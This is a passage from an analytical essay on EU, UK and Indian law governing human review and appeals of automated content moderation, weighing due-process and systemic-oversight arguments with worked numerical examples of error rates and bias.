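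It is unclear how much human work this requires. Suppose a platform receives 100,000 complaints a day. Having a person spend three minutes on each would clearly comply, but it would take 5,000 hours, or 625 people working eight-hour days. It would take less staff time to have a language model propose each answer and a person confirm it in a few seconds. It would take even less if the model decided every complaint and staff checked a 1 percent sample, adjusting the model when they found errors. Staff would then be supervising the system, but software alone would have decided 99 percent of the complaints.

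The DSA's recital 58, part of the explanatory text before the articles, favours the user by describing complaint systems as "subject to human review where automated means are used". Recitals help judges interpret a law but don't create duties alone, and some lawyers read Article 20(6) as a requirement to supervise the system rather than each decision. Even on that reading, a platform could hardly reject an appeal on classifier scores alone, as Meta did with the Al-Shifa video. Article 20(6) also prevents Meta from leaving ordinary appeals in the EU entirely to software, including its new language models.

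The 2021 Santa Clara Principles call for appeals to be decided by someone who had no part in the original decision and who knows the language and cultural context of the post. The DSA requires only "appropriately qualified" staff, so a platform could argue that a moderator with upper-intermediate Portuguese is qualified to judge a Portuguese joke, and that the moderator who removed a post may also review it.

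### Stricter wording for copyright and terrorist content

The EU's 2019 Copyright Directive applies to services such as YouTube that make money by organising and promoting large amounts of copyrighted material uploaded by their users. These services must make their best efforts to keep out works that rights holders have identified, which in practice usually means matching uploads against a database. A correct match can still lead to a wrongful removal. For example, if a film critic includes 20 seconds of a film in a review, the software will recognise the film but can't easily detect that the clip is quoted for criticism, which the law allows.

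Article 17(9) of the directive therefore requires a complaint system in which decisions to block or remove uploads "shall be subject to human review". This is stricter than the DSA's wording because it does not let platforms merely supervise software. Software can still block the critic's video at upload, and a person may see it only if the critic complains. The Court of Justice of the European Union upheld the filtering rules in 2022 after Poland challenged them, but on the understanding that filters must distinguish adequately between lawful and unlawful uploads.

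For terrorist content, Regulation 2021/784 requires human involvement even if nobody has complained. Article 5 applies once a national authority has found that a service is exposed to such content, for example because the service has received two or more final removal orders in the previous 12 months. The service must then take measures of its choice against the content. If it chooses technical measures, it must provide safeguards, "in particular through human oversight and verification", to ensure accuracy and avoid removing other material. This includes journalism, which the regulation protects, since a classifier can mistake a news report that shows an Islamic State video for the original.

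| Law | Can software act first? | What people must do |
|---|---|---|
| DSA, Article 20(6) | Yes | Supervise decisions on complaints, which may not be solely automated |
| Copyright Directive, Article 17(9) | Yes | Review contested decisions to block or remove uploads |
| Regulation 2021/784, Article 5 | Yes, with safeguards in place | Oversee the technology and verify its results, even if nobody complains |

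The terrorist-content rule covers the most stages, but it doesn't specify how many posts people must verify. If a service checked one match in ten, a regulator would have to decide whether that was enough.

### When data protection law limits automated moderation

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to certain decisions that software makes alone. In *SCHUFA* (2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union treated this right as a prohibition in principle, so a company can violate it even if the person affected never objects.

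The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) brings together the EU's national data protection authorities. The EDPB's *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (2025), a draft for public consultation, applied Article 22 to moderation. The board's reasoning comes down to four questions about a removal or suspension:

1. Did software make the decision alone?
2. Did the decision have a legal effect on the person, or a similarly significant one?
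3. If so, does an exception apply? The decision may be necessary for a contract, the person may have explicitly consented, or EU or national law may authorise it and provide suitable safeguards.
4. Did the decision rest on sensitive data, such as health, religion or political opinions? If it did, the platform also needs explicit consent or a reason of substantial public interest.

The *SCHUFA* case bears on the first question. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had scored a loan applicant, and a lender then refused the loan. The agency argued that it had only supplied a number and the lender had made the decision. The judges held that if a lender "draws strongly" on such a score, producing the score is itself an automated decision. Otherwise the applicant would have had little protection, because the lender could not explain the score and the agency would not have been required to explain it.

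In the draft, the EDPB applied the same phrase to a platform's own moderators, so a removal still counts as solely automated if the moderator draws strongly on the software's recommendation. This goes beyond *SCHUFA*, where one company passed the score to another, but it fits older guidance, which the board cited, that a company can't avoid Article 22 "by fabricating human involvement". The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the result.

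Outsiders can't easily tell whether reviewers meet this standard. If moderators confirm 99 of every 100 flags, the software may have been right 99 times, or the moderators may have barely looked. A platform could find out by falsely flagging posts it knows to be harmless, adding them to the review queue and counting how many the moderators clear. If courts read the similar words in Article 20(6) of the DSA the same way, confirming the software's decision without examining the post would not be enough on appeal either.

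The second question excludes many ordinary removals. According to the guidance the EDPB relied on, a decision is significant if it can seriously affect someone's circumstances or choices, has a lasting impact, or leads to exclusion or discrimination. The board thought that some removals could qualify, and that suspending people for repeated abuse was likely to affect their rights significantly.

### The Dutch and Belgian cases

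Danny Mekić, whose X account became harder to find after he criticised the European Commission in October 2023, brought two cases in Amsterdam and won both in July 2024. *District Court of Amsterdam rules that X has violated the DSA* (Golunova, 2024) reports that in one case the court found X had broken the DSA by hiding his account from search suggestions without a proper statement of reasons, and by failing to give users a single point of contact. The court rejected X's argument that the duty to give reasons did not apply because the restriction covered the whole account and not just one post. It also awarded Mekić damages, the first under the DSA that the legal scholar Leerssen knew of (*The DSA's first shadow banning case*, 2024).

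In the other case, the court applied the GDPR. The law firm Pinsent Masons reports that the court ordered X to explain which factors its automated process had used. X also had to disclose the "reputation scores" and labels attached to Mekić's account, and the records of an internal system called Guano, which tracks the moderation actions taken on an account. The court gave X one month to comply and set a penalty of 4,000 euros for each day of delay.

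X appealed, and the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled against it on 14 April 2026. Mekić had received only about 10 percent of his data, according to MLex's *X must grant user access to his own data* (2026), and X had withheld the rest, citing possible company secrets. ICTRecht's *Data & Privacy Case Law Blog* (2026) concluded that companies can't use trade secrecy as a blanket ground for refusing access.

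Mekić won only information in the GDPR case. The restriction was temporary, he had learned of it from other people, and the appeal ruling came two and a half years after it began. A right that takes so long to enforce is little help to a user who wants a post back this week.

A court of appeal in Ghent, Belgium, also applied the GDPR to moderation, in a politician's case against Meta over removals and reduced visibility. According to BDK Advokati's *Recent judicial scrutiny of the shadow banning practices*, the court found that Meta had failed to tell the politician that it used automated decision-making, how its logic worked or what consequences to expect.

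### What changed in the final guidelines

The EDPB received 33 responses to its draft, 18 of them from companies and business associations. Google (2025) objected to extending Article 22 to automated moderation because the DSA expressly authorises it and treats some automation as essential. Meta accused the board of exceeding its mandate and warned that the GDPR could become "a general restriction on any algorithmic processing". EDRi (2025), a network of European digital-rights groups, welcomed the board's recognition that platforms must respect users' data rights when they moderate.

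The EDPB adopted the final version of its *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (2026) on 17 September 2026. According to its report on the consultation (EDPB, 2026), the text now recognises content moderation as a matter of substantial public interest, and the DSA as a law that provides the safeguards Article 22 requires. The draft had already treated the DSA's system for reporting illegal content as such a law, but only in passing.

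This agrees with much of Google's argument. A platform may remove reported posts automatically, even when this seriously affects the user, provided the safeguards work. The reference to substantial public interest matters because posts often contain sensitive data. The breast cancer image concerned health, and a hate speech classifier constantly processes statements about religion and politics. If platforms needed each user's explicit consent before software could act on such posts, many would have to stop using the software.

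In *SCHUFA*, the judges wrote that the safeguards must at least let the person affected obtain human intervention, give their own view and contest the decision. Most users of online platforms get these safeguards through the complaint system in Article 20 of the DSA. A small company exempt from Article 20 may have to offer human review in some other way if its software makes decisions with serious effects.

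It is also unclear whether the board's change covers posts that are legal but break a platform's own rules, because it appears in the part of the guidelines on reports of illegal content. Platforms can argue that the DSA's duties to give reasons and handle complaints apply equally to breaches of their terms. A user could answer that a law regulating these decisions does not necessarily authorise software to make them alone.

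### Why the AI Act's oversight rule does not apply

Article 14 of the EU's 2024 AI Act, on human oversight, seems at first to fit moderation well. It requires developers to design systems so that people can understand the systems' limits, override their output and stop them. It also mentions automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking.

However, Article 14 covers only systems with uses the Act lists as "high-risk", such as ranking job applicants, assessing creditworthiness or helping judges apply the law. Moderating social network posts is not on the list, so a classifier that detects threats or nudity is not covered. A moderation tool could be covered if it also performed a listed task, such as sorting people by sensitive traits based on their faces.

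EU lawmakers left the risks of large platforms mainly to the DSA, which requires companies to assess and reduce them. As a result, an employer that uses software to sort 200 job applications needs a system designed for human oversight, but no equivalent design rule applies to a platform that uses software to judge a billion posts a day. One argument for this difference is that losing out on a job usually matters more than losing a post, though the argument is weaker for someone who earns a living through an account.

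### Independent dispute settlement

Users who don't trust a platform to review itself can turn to a dispute settlement body, an independent organisation that reviews platform decisions outside court. Article 21 of the DSA lets users choose any certified body that handles their kind of dispute. They don't have to complain to the platform first, and they can still go to court.

A national regulator certifies each body for up to five years. To qualify, the body must be independent of platforms and users, including financially, and have expertise in the relevant law or platform rules. It must publish fair procedures and work in at least one official EU language. It may not tie its reviewers' pay to the outcome of cases.

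The body must normally decide within 90 days, or 180 in very complex disputes. A ruling after 90 days would come too late for the post about the oaks, which advertised a meeting on Thursday. The delay matters less for a suspended account or a video with lasting value.

The fees favour users. Suppose a body charges the platform 100 euros per case and the user 5. The platform pays its 100 euros whether it wins or loses. If the user wins, the platform also refunds the user's 5 euros and other reasonable expenses. If the platform wins, the user loses only the 5 euros and has to cover the platform's costs only if the user clearly acted in bad faith. Platforms can reasonably complain that 100 euros is far more than it costs them to review one post, and that a body earns more when more users bring cases. But any substantial fee for users would make it pointless for them to dispute most removals.

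The main weakness is that the dispute settlement body can't impose its decision. Platforms must engage with it in good faith, but they may refuse to restore a post after losing. They may also decline a case if a dispute about the same content on the same grounds has already been resolved. The route's effectiveness therefore depends on how often platforms take part and comply, which the bodies' caseloads help to show.

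### Equal treatment

A platform can apply one rule and one threshold to everybody and still make more mistakes about some groups than others. Suppose a classifier wrongly removes 2 percent of harmless posts in German and 6 percent of harmless posts in Arabic. The error-rate gap is 4 percentage points, and an Arabic speaker is three times as likely to lose a harmless post. No provision of the DSA sets a maximum gap, but several bear on it:

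- Article 14(4) requires companies of every size to enforce their terms in a "diligent, objective and proportionate" way, with due regard for users' fundamental rights.
- Article 20(4) requires platforms to handle complaints in a way that is timely, non-discriminatory, diligent and non-arbitrary.
- Article 34 requires very large platforms to assess, at least once a year, the risks their services pose to fundamental rights, including non-discrimination.
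- Article 35 requires very large platforms to take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against those risks.

Article 14(4) refers to the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights, which prohibits discrimination on grounds that include ethnic origin, religion, disability, sexual orientation and language, though the article itself doesn't use the word "discrimination". The reference to the Charter matters because private companies don't normally have the same duties to users that governments do. IRIS Merlin (2025), a legal information service of the European Audiovisual Observatory, reports that the judges in the Ghent case would not let the politician invoke freedom of expression directly against Meta, but held that it could influence how they interpreted Meta's duty to perform its contracts in good faith. The politician had also argued that the reduced visibility broke Belgian anti-discrimination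 law, but the judges found it unnecessary to decide that point.

An individual would struggle to prove discrimination, because the Arabic speaker in the example sees one removal, not the rates of 2 and 6 percent. Articles 34 and 35 suit the problem better because they require the company, which has the data, to investigate. Its risk assessment must cover moderation systems and take account of regional and linguistic differences. The company must also do an assessment before it introduces a feature likely to have a critical impact on these risks. Replacing human reviewers with language models could well count as such a feature.

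If the platform finds the 4-point gap, it could collect better Arabic training data, hire more Arabic-speaking reviewers or have people review more Arabic posts before they are removed. It could also set a higher removal threshold for Arabic, but then more real threats would stay up. The terms "reasonable" and "proportionate" leave the platform considerable choice among these measures, subject to an annual independent audit and supervision by the European Commission.

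India addresses bias in the software more directly. Its Information Technology Rules of 2021 cover automated tools that large social media companies use to find depictions of rape and child sexual abuse, or exact copies of material they have already removed. Rule 4(4) requires "appropriate human oversight" of these tools and a periodic review of their accuracy and fairness, "the propensity of bias and discrimination", and their effect on privacy and security.

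The EU has no rule this explicit about testing moderation tools for bias, but the Indian rule doesn't cover ordinary hate speech classifiers, where dialect and slang matter more, or require companies to publish the results. A tool that is equally inaccurate for everyone could pass the fairness part of a review, which is presumably why the rule lists accuracy separately.

India also lets users appeal to committees appointed by the central government, and platforms must obey the committees' orders. This solves a problem with the EU's dispute settlement bodies, which must be independent but rely on platforms' cooperation because their decisions aren't binding. However, it also gives government appointees power over what critics of the government may post.

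### The United Kingdom

Britain's Online Safety Act 2023 requires services to offer a complaints procedure that is easy to use, including for children, and to take appropriate action on complaints. Users can challenge warnings, bans and the removal of posts the service judged illegal. They can also complain if "proactive technology", meaning software that scans for problematic content or behaviour, restricts a post in a way that the terms of service do not allow for.

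The Act does not require a person to decide every appeal, and neither do the regulator Ofcom's first codes for illegal content, which took effect in March 2025. Under the codes, larger or riskier services should consider how severe the penalty was and whether software made the decision when they choose which appeals to handle first. Meta's review queue, by contrast, prioritises posts that could do harm.

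Under the codes, a service should also restore a post after a successful appeal and, where it can, stop its software from removing the same content again. Such a rule could have stopped the repeated removals of the Colombian cartoon. The DSA requires platforms to reverse a wrong decision but doesn't explicitly require them to correct the software behind it.

Ofcom is more specific about image matching for child abuse material, saying that human reviewers should check an appropriate proportion of the matches. In June 2025 it proposed that some services use proactive technology against more kinds of content, including fraud and the encouragement of suicide, if suitable tools exist. The Act requires Ofcom to consider how accurate, effective and free of bias such technology is when recommending it. In India, companies themselves must check for bias in the tools they already use.

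British users have no general counterpart to the EU's dispute settlement bodies. Ofcom supervises services as a whole and doesn't rule on individual complaints. The British rules may do more to get moderation software corrected after a successful appeal, but users whose appeals fail have fewer ways to challenge the decision.

### The Commission's case against Meta

The European Commission's case against Meta partly concerns the DSA's rules on complaints. The Commission opened formal proceedings on 30 April 2024 and published preliminary findings in October 2025. One of its concerns was that people who appealed on Facebook and Instagram could not explain themselves or supply evidence. Meta already offered stock explanations, such as "it was a joke", but choosing that option does not tell the reviewer what the joke was or why the software misunderstood it.

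The Commission also objected to how hard it was to report illegal content. Users needed 11 to 20 clicks to reach the reporting tool, according to The Brussels Times' *EU forces Meta to streamline challenges to Facebook and Instagram moderation* (2026). This also affected appeals, because only someone who has filed a report can contest the platform's refusal to act on it.

Meta offered changes, and on 30 November 2026 the Commission made them legally binding. The announcement, the European Commission's *Commission accepts Meta’s commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content*, gives Meta four months to carry them out, which means until the end of March 2027. The Brussels Times' *Meta commits to binding EU reporting measures* (2026) describes the main ones:

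| Before | After |
|---|---|
| 11 to 20 clicks to reach the reporting tool | Two clicks |
| Users had to supply a legal explanation themselves | Common categories such as fraud and illegal goods |
| Language suggesting that users consult a lawyer before reporting | Meta removes it |
| No way to add an explanation or evidence to an appeal | A text box and up to three supporting files |

Meta will also separate reports of illegal content from reports that a post breaks Meta's own rules. The right to challenge a refusal under Article 20 depends on reporting the content as illegal, so a user who chooses the wrong form may lose that right without knowing it.

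The text box could help in cases that depend on context. The user who posted the breast cancer image could have explained that it was part of an awareness campaign and attached the campaign's poster, giving a reviewer the information that the nudity classifier lacked. But a text box does not ensure that a person reads the explanation, because a language model can process it as easily as a post. Article 20(6) still governs how far Meta may automate the decision on an appeal.

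The Commission accepted the commitments and ended this part of the case without finding that Meta had broken the law. It can fine Meta if the company fails to keep the commitments. In *Meta bessert oberflächlich nach*, an article on the German digital-rights site netzpolitik.org, Ströbele Romero (2026) calls the improvements superficial and points out that unjustified account suspensions remain a problem. An easier form helps someone who has lost an account only if the reviewer is able and willing to overrule the software.

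## Arguments for and against individual explanation, human review and appeal

Article 20(6) of the DSA requires qualified staff to supervise decisions on complaints, but it doesn't specify what they should achieve. Staff need more time and power to catch mistakes than to explain a decision the platform has already made. Much of the argument about appeals comes from disagreement over this purpose. Civil society groups want a person to hear each user's complaint. Some legal scholars would rather have people examine the system as a whole, and Meta wants language models to take over much of the routine review. Establishing how often reviewers or models are right takes evidence, but reasoning alone can show that even appeals that worked well would achieve little unless the platform also learned from them.

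### What a person in the system is for

Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), in *Humans in the Loop*, list nine reasons why lawmakers might put a person into an automated decision process. Five of them matter most here:

| Purpose | Example in moderation | What the person needs |
|---|---|---|
| Correcting errors | Restoring the breast cancer image | The context of the post and the power to reverse the decision |
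| Giving reasons | Telling a user which words broke the rule | Knowledge of how the platform reached the decision |
| Respecting dignity | Hearing someone who has lost an account | Time to listen and respond |
| Carrying responsibility | Answering for a wrongful suspension | Power, information, judgment and time |
| Slowing the process | Checking an image before it enters a bank | A decision that can wait |

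People can also stop a malfunctioning system or help users deal with it. The last two reasons are less admirable. Lawmakers may want to protect jobs, or to show that they have done something about automation, whether or not their measures work.

The most obvious purpose of human review is to correct errors, and Crootof and colleagues give an example from outside moderation. Michigan's unemployment agency used software called MIDAS to accuse people of benefit fraud. A later audit found that 93 percent of the accusations made without human involvement were wrong, compared with 44 percent of those a person had reviewed. This wasn't an experiment, so the cases that reached a reviewer may have differed from the rest. If review did account for the difference, it prevented many false accusations but still left almost half of the reviewed ones wrong.

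A person who explains a removal without knowing how the software reached it can only supply a plausible justification afterwards. A language model's rationale has the same weakness.

The strong form of the argument from dignity holds that being judged by a machine is degrading in itself, so any human involvement helps. The weak form holds that a person helps only by doing something useful, such as listening to the user's side. Griffin and Stallman (2024), in *A Systemic Approach to Implementing the DSA's Human-in-the-Loop Requirement*, reject the strong form for moderation. They doubt that having a badly paid worker on the other side of the world glance at a post serves anyone's dignity. They also consider protecting these jobs a very bad reason for human review, because the work is stressful, repetitive and sometimes traumatic. Their objection does not refute the weak form, at least for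 serious decisions, and they themselves want people who lose a whole account to be able to talk to a person.

Responsibility can also fall on the wrong person. The researcher M.C. Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who absorbs the blame when an automated system fails, much as the front of a car absorbs a crash. A contract moderator with 20 seconds per post could easily become one. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) likewise warns against making scapegoats of reviewers, since the failures are often beyond their control. Griffin and Stallman think using human review to assign responsibility matters less under the DSA, which already makes the platform answerable.

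Slowing down moderation decisions leaves threats up while they wait for a reviewer. Delay makes more sense for decisions that the software will repeat. If Meta had required a second person to approve adding the Colombian cartoon to the image bank, the delay would have affected one entry and could have prevented all the removals that followed.

### The case for due process

Administrative law developed its procedures to protect individuals from the power of the state. Fischman-Afori argues in *Content Moderation by AI Systems* that platforms control so much of public debate that they should follow similar procedures: give reasons that people can understand, have someone with real discretion review the decision, and let the user be heard. These procedures depend on one another, because users can't contest a decision without knowing the reason for it, and a hearing is useless if the reviewer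 can't overrule the software.

Fischman-Afori cites a 2018 report by David Kaye, then UN Special Rapporteur on freedom of expression, which drew on a global survey and found that the private sector did not protect free speech adequately. Kaye later wrote in the book *Speech Police* that, ideally, a person would evaluate flagged content before the platform took it down (cited in Klonick 2023, *Of Systems Thinking and Straw Men*). EFF asks for somewhat less. It wants software to help moderators rather than replace them, users to be able to supply context, and human moderators to decide appeals promptly.

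Fischman-Afori argues that the reviewer must be human because an AI system doesn't weigh the circumstances of a case and only measures how similar the case is to past ones. That is a fair description of a classifier, but it fits LLM moderation less well, because a language model can process both the rule's exceptions and the user's explanation. A better argument for human review may be that people can notice when a rule produces an absurd result that its drafters didn't foresee. That helps only if the platform lets reviewers act on what they notice, and Griffin and Stallman describe moderators who must follow rigid workflows and meet demanding quotas.

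The argument for a hearing applies no matter who decides. The resident who posted about the oaks knows that "I'm going to kill somebody" was an exaggeration, and the platform can't learn that through more computing power. Advocates of due process also argue on moral grounds that being right in 99 percent of other cases doesn't excuse a platform for wrongly closing an account that provides someone's income. This argument is much stronger for a lost livelihood than for a hidden comment, and most moderation decisions are more like hiding a comment.

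### Douek's objection

In *Content Moderation as Systems Thinking* (Douek, 2022), the legal scholar Evelyn Douek argues that comparing moderation with courts is a mistake. She says lawyers keep asking for more notice and more appeals because they picture moderation as a series of small free-speech trials. She describes it instead as "a project of mass speech administration", and calls the procedures modelled on courts "accountability theatre".

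In an interview with Hendrix (2022) for the Tech Policy Press podcast *The Sunday Show*, Douek estimated that Facebook had made some 300,000 removal decisions since the conversation began. Errors are certain at that scale, and her earlier article *Governing Online Speech* argues that the real choice is which errors to prefer and how many to accept. For example, early in the pandemic Facebook banned advertisements for masks, and the ban also affected volunteers who were making them. A looser ban would have spared the volunteers but let through more sellers of counterfeit masks. Facebook had to choose between these outcomes before reviewing any individual advertisement, so an appeal comes too late to affect that choice.

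Appeals also represent some people's interests much better than others'. Douek pointed to figures from the Oversight Board, which had received 20 appeals from people whose own posts Meta had removed for every one from someone who wanted another person's post taken down. She saw no reason to think that Facebook was 20 times worse at removing posts than at leaving them up. People care more about their own posts. Appeals to the Board come after Meta's own process, so the ratio for ordinary appeals may differ. But the incentive is the same, so a platform guided by appeals would hear far more about wrongful removals than about missed violations.

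A simple calculation supports Douek's position. The inputs are invented, and the real rates are a matter for the evidence on appeal outcomes. Suppose a platform wrongly removes 100,000 posts in a month, users appeal against 3 percent of these removals, and 80 percent of the appeals succeed:

- Users appeal against 3,000 of the removals.
- The platform restores 2,400 posts, or 2.4 percent of those it wrongly removed.
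- The other 97,600 stay down.

If users appeal against a share *a* of wrongful removals and a share *s* of those appeals succeed, appeals restore *a* × *s* of the wrongly removed posts. Better reviewers can raise only *s*, so at an appeal rate of 3 percent, even reviewers who never made a mistake would restore only 3 percent of the posts. Doubling the appeal rate to 6 percent at the current success rate would restore more, but would still leave over 95 percent of the errors uncorrected.

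The result changes if the platform uses the appeals to find out why its software went wrong. Suppose the 2,400 successful appeals reveal a few images wrongly added to its image bank and a misread slang term, which together cause a tenth of all wrongful removals. Correcting these errors would prevent 10,000 wrongful removals the next month, more than four times as many as the appeals reversed, and would protect users who would never have complained. Without this step, errors can persist, as with the Colombian cartoon that stayed in Meta's image bank despite more than 200 successful appeals.

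Douek's remedies apply earlier in the process. She would separate the staff who enforce the rules from those who lobby governments or pursue growth, since reporting on Facebook had shown other teams interfering in enforcement. She would also require annual moderation plans, compliance reports and audits. Preventing lobbyists from influencing a decision seems better than relying on the affected user to appeal it.

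Kate Klonick, another legal scholar, agrees that single decisions are a poor way to signal that a system needs to change, and that appeals often bring users too little, too late. But she objects to treating the two approaches as alternatives. She argues that appeals are part of the system, so people who think in terms of systems should want to improve them too, and that dismissing them endangers protections that advocates spent years winning. She adds that audits and compliance reports can also become theatre. The management scholar Ethan Bernstein found that closer observation of factory workers could lead them to hide what they were doing, and a platform that knows what its auditors will measure has a similar incentive. Klonick also worries about giving a government agency power over the "quality" of moderation when nobody has defined the word.

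Douek is right that an appeal system, however good, can't correct most errors directly. She also claims that no evidence shows human appeals make decisions more accurate, but missing evidence is weaker than evidence that they don't. Her point also doesn't answer the moral claim, because a person who has lost an account has a complaint even if hearing it helps nobody else.

### Supervising the system instead

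Griffin and Stallman apply the systemic view to the DSA. They point out that recital 58 makes complaint systems, not individual complaints, subject to human review, and conclude that people have to supervise the whole process but don't necessarily have to look at each case.

The article is less helpful to them, because its ban on relying solely on automation applies to "decisions". If only software has seen a complaint, the user can reasonably say that its rejection broke this rule, even if experts checked a sample of other complaints. The recital's grammar therefore doesn't settle the question.

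Their practical argument is stronger. Facebook alone had about 15,000 moderators, and Griffin and Stallman think that giving such a workforce more cases would mostly produce more rubber-stamping. They cite automation bias, which researchers have measured in experiments. To see how much it could matter, suppose the software flags 1,000 posts, of which 530 broke no rule, and a person reviews every one. A careful reviewer catches 80 percent of the wrong flags, while one who usually defers to the machine catches 30 percent. For simplicity, neither clears a post that did break a rule.

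| | Careful reviewer | Deferential reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong flags caught | 424 | 159 |
| Wrong flags left | 106 | 371 |
| Precision after review | 82% | 56% |

Precision would be 47 percent without review, so even the deferential reviewer improves it slightly. In both cases, the platform can truthfully say that a person reviewed every removal. A law that requires only that a person be involved treats the two columns as equal, although the second has more than three times as many wrongful removals.

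Real reviewers also wrongly clear some posts that break the rules. If the careful reviewer does this with 10 percent of the 470 true violations, 47 harmful posts stay up, and precision falls slightly, to 80 percent. Whether the benefits of review justify leaving those posts up depends on whether they are rude jokes or threats.

Crootof and colleagues would design the work around the reviewer's known weaknesses. US rail regulations, for example, require designers of train-control systems to guard against operators relying too heavily on the machine, and to give them timely feedback on what it did and why. A platform could hide the software's verdict until the reviewer has recorded an independent one, or allow more time for difficult posts. The DSA does not require this. Griffin and Stallman note that it contains almost nothing about moderators' pay, working conditions or training beyond some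 reporting requirements for very large platforms.

They would prefer a smaller, better-paid group of experts who review statistically representative samples of decisions. The reviewers would need to see what triggered the software, and their corrections would have to improve it. For instance, if the software misclassified a news report about terrorism as recruitment propaganda, they would identify the features that distinguish the two. Staff could also shift their attention to political misinformation before an election, or watch for groups that coordinate to abuse the complaint system.

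Random sampling measures a platform's errors better than appeals do, but it corrects fewer of them. Suppose the platform that wrongly removes 100,000 posts a month removes 1 million in total. If experts review a random 1,000 of these, they will find about 100 mistakes, which puts the error rate at 10 percent, give or take about 2 points. The sample includes posts by users who would never have appealed, so it is much more representative than complaints are. But it restores only about 100 posts, whereas the appeals restored 2,400. Replacing appeals with sampling would therefore leave more mistakes uncorrected, at least until the platform fixed their causes.

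Griffin and Stallman partly allow for this by matching the review to the stakes. Users who lose all access to a platform could appeal to a person and communicate with them, with narrow exceptions such as spam accounts. A hidden comment would get less review. This meets the most serious due-process complaint, and platforms could probably afford it because they suspend far fewer accounts than they remove comments. It offers less to someone who keeps their account but loses their most important post, as might happen to a journalist with footage of a war crime.

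### Why one case at a time cannot reveal a pattern

Suppose two groups of users, A and B, each publish 10,000 harmless posts, and the software wrongly removes 200 posts by group A and 400 by group B. A reviewer who opens one of those 400 posts can recognize the mistake and restore the post, but can't tell from that post alone that the software makes this mistake twice as often for group B.

Keeping a tally wouldn't solve the problem, because the same tally fits two different situations:

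| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongful removals that reviewers see | 200 | 400 |
| Error rate if B published 10,000 harmless posts | 2% | 4% |
| Error rate if B published 20,000 harmless posts | 2% | 2% |

In the last row, the software treats both groups equally, but group B posts more. To tell the situations apart, someone has to know how many harmless posts each group published, including those the software left alone, which never reach a reviewer. No single reviewer sees all the cases either. If 60 people share the 600 cases, each gets about ten, with perhaps three from group A and seven from group B, and that difference could easily be chance. Where a platform assigns posts by language, a reviewer of Arabic posts may also have no German ones to compare them with.

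Appeal counts can mislead a platform about which group has the bigger problem. Suppose 200 users are affected in group A and 400 in group B. If 5 percent of those in A appeal but only 1 percent of those in B do, perhaps because users in B read the form's language poorly, the platform receives ten appeals from A and four from B.

Good case-by-case review doesn't remove the disparity either. If reviewers examined every removal and caught 80 percent of the mistakes in both groups, 40 wrongful removals would remain for group A and 80 for group B. Both groups would be much better off, and the gap between their error rates would shrink from 2 percentage points to 0.4, but group B would still lose harmless posts twice as often as group A.

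Personalised feeds also make it hard for outsiders to detect removals, according to Nahmias and Perel's *The Oversight of Content Moderation by AI* (2021). Users who don't see a post can't tell whether the platform removed it or merely predicted that it wouldn't interest them, and there is no common feed to check against. Nahmias and Perel therefore want external audits as well as internal checks. The Dangerous Speech Project makes a similar demand in *Content Moderation Needs Auditing at Scale, Starting with Israel and Palestine*. One of the best-known figures on unequal treatment came from internal documents leaked by the Meta whistleblower Frances Haugen. According to EFF, they showed that the company's software for detecting terrorist content had wrongly deleted nonviolent Arabic posts 77 percent of the time.

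This is the most serious limit on the due-process case, since even flawless individual hearings could leave a discriminatory system in place. Some supporters recognize the problem. EFF, for example, asks for regular bias audits alongside human appeals, with particular attention to smaller languages and conflict zones. Complaints can also help auditors decide where to look. If several Moroccan users explain that the software misread the same phrase, their complaints don't establish a pattern, but an analyst can test for one. A random sample of 1,000 removals might contain only ten posts in Maghrebi Arabic, too few to reveal much, so auditors would have to decide in advance to examine more of them.

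### The case for automation first

Meta's case begins with the weaknesses of human reviewers, who get tired and bored and may judge the same post differently. In the announcement quoted by Social Media Today, Meta wrote that its new systems would take on work better suited to technology, "like repetitive reviews of graphic content", and areas such as drug sales and scams, where offenders keep changing tactics. Sparing people from watching violent videos all day is a benefit, whatever the effect on accuracy.

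The systemic critics agree with some of this. Douek told Hendrix that "humans are pretty fallible too" and asked for data to support the assumption that a human appeal improves accuracy. Griffin and Stallman also want fewer people doing routine review. But they would spend the savings on experts who check the software, and it isn't clear how much Meta will spend on them. The company says it will strengthen its "internal systems and workforce". Social Media Today notes that the announcement came days after reports of plans to cut up to 20 percent of its staff.

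In the longer passage that Social Media Today quotes, Meta promises to deploy its new AI systems once they "consistently perform better" than its current methods. The Star's *Meta to reduce role of outside content moderators in favour of AI* (2026) instead reports those words as a claim that the systems already perform better. Meta did publish some favourable early results, but its promise isn't evidence that the systems have met this condition.

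Crootof and colleagues regard the idea of giving routine cases to machines and hard cases to people as a trap, because combining people and software creates a new system with problems of its own. Doctors who defer to diagnostic software may gradually lose the skill to notice when it is wrong, and the same could happen to moderators who rarely judge an ordinary post. Moderators' judgments of ordinary posts also supply fresh examples for training and testing the models. Without them, a platform would increasingly be comparing its software with the output of other software.

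Companies may automate for reasons unrelated to accuracy. Crootof and colleagues cite a claim that YouTube automates copyright removals partly because a human reviewer would be expected to consider fair use, the American doctrine that permits some unlicensed copying. That assessment is slow and expensive. If automation lets a company avoid an assessment that the law calls for, a lower cost per decision doesn't show that the decisions are better.

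Supporters of automation-first moderation have a good reply to the due-process case when the removed content is an ordinary comment. A user whose joke was wrongly removed presumably wants it back, and gains little from a human reviewer who is more likely than a model to make a mistake. The reply is less convincing when someone has lost an account and wants to be heard. Meta seems to accept this, since it intends to keep people in charge of appeals against disabled accounts. Aswad and colleagues, the co-chairs of the Oversight Board, consider independent oversight necessary whether people or AI systems do the moderating.

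Even for ordinary comments, the reply depends on the model being better for the user in question, not just on average. Of the 530 wrong flags in the earlier example, 106 of which the careful reviewer left in place, 50 might be on posts in one dialect. A language model that replaced the reviewer might catch 90 percent of the wrong flags on the other 480 posts but none of the 50, because it learned from labels based on misreadings of the dialect.

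| Wrong flags left | Careful reviewer | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Posts in the dialect | 10 | 50 |
| All other posts | 96 | 48 |
| Total | 106 | 98 |

The model makes fewer mistakes overall, and most users are better off with it, but speakers of the dialect lose five times as many harmless posts as they did under the human reviewer. If Meta compared only the total number of mistakes, this model would pass its test for deployment.

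## Studies of how users respond to explanations and appeals

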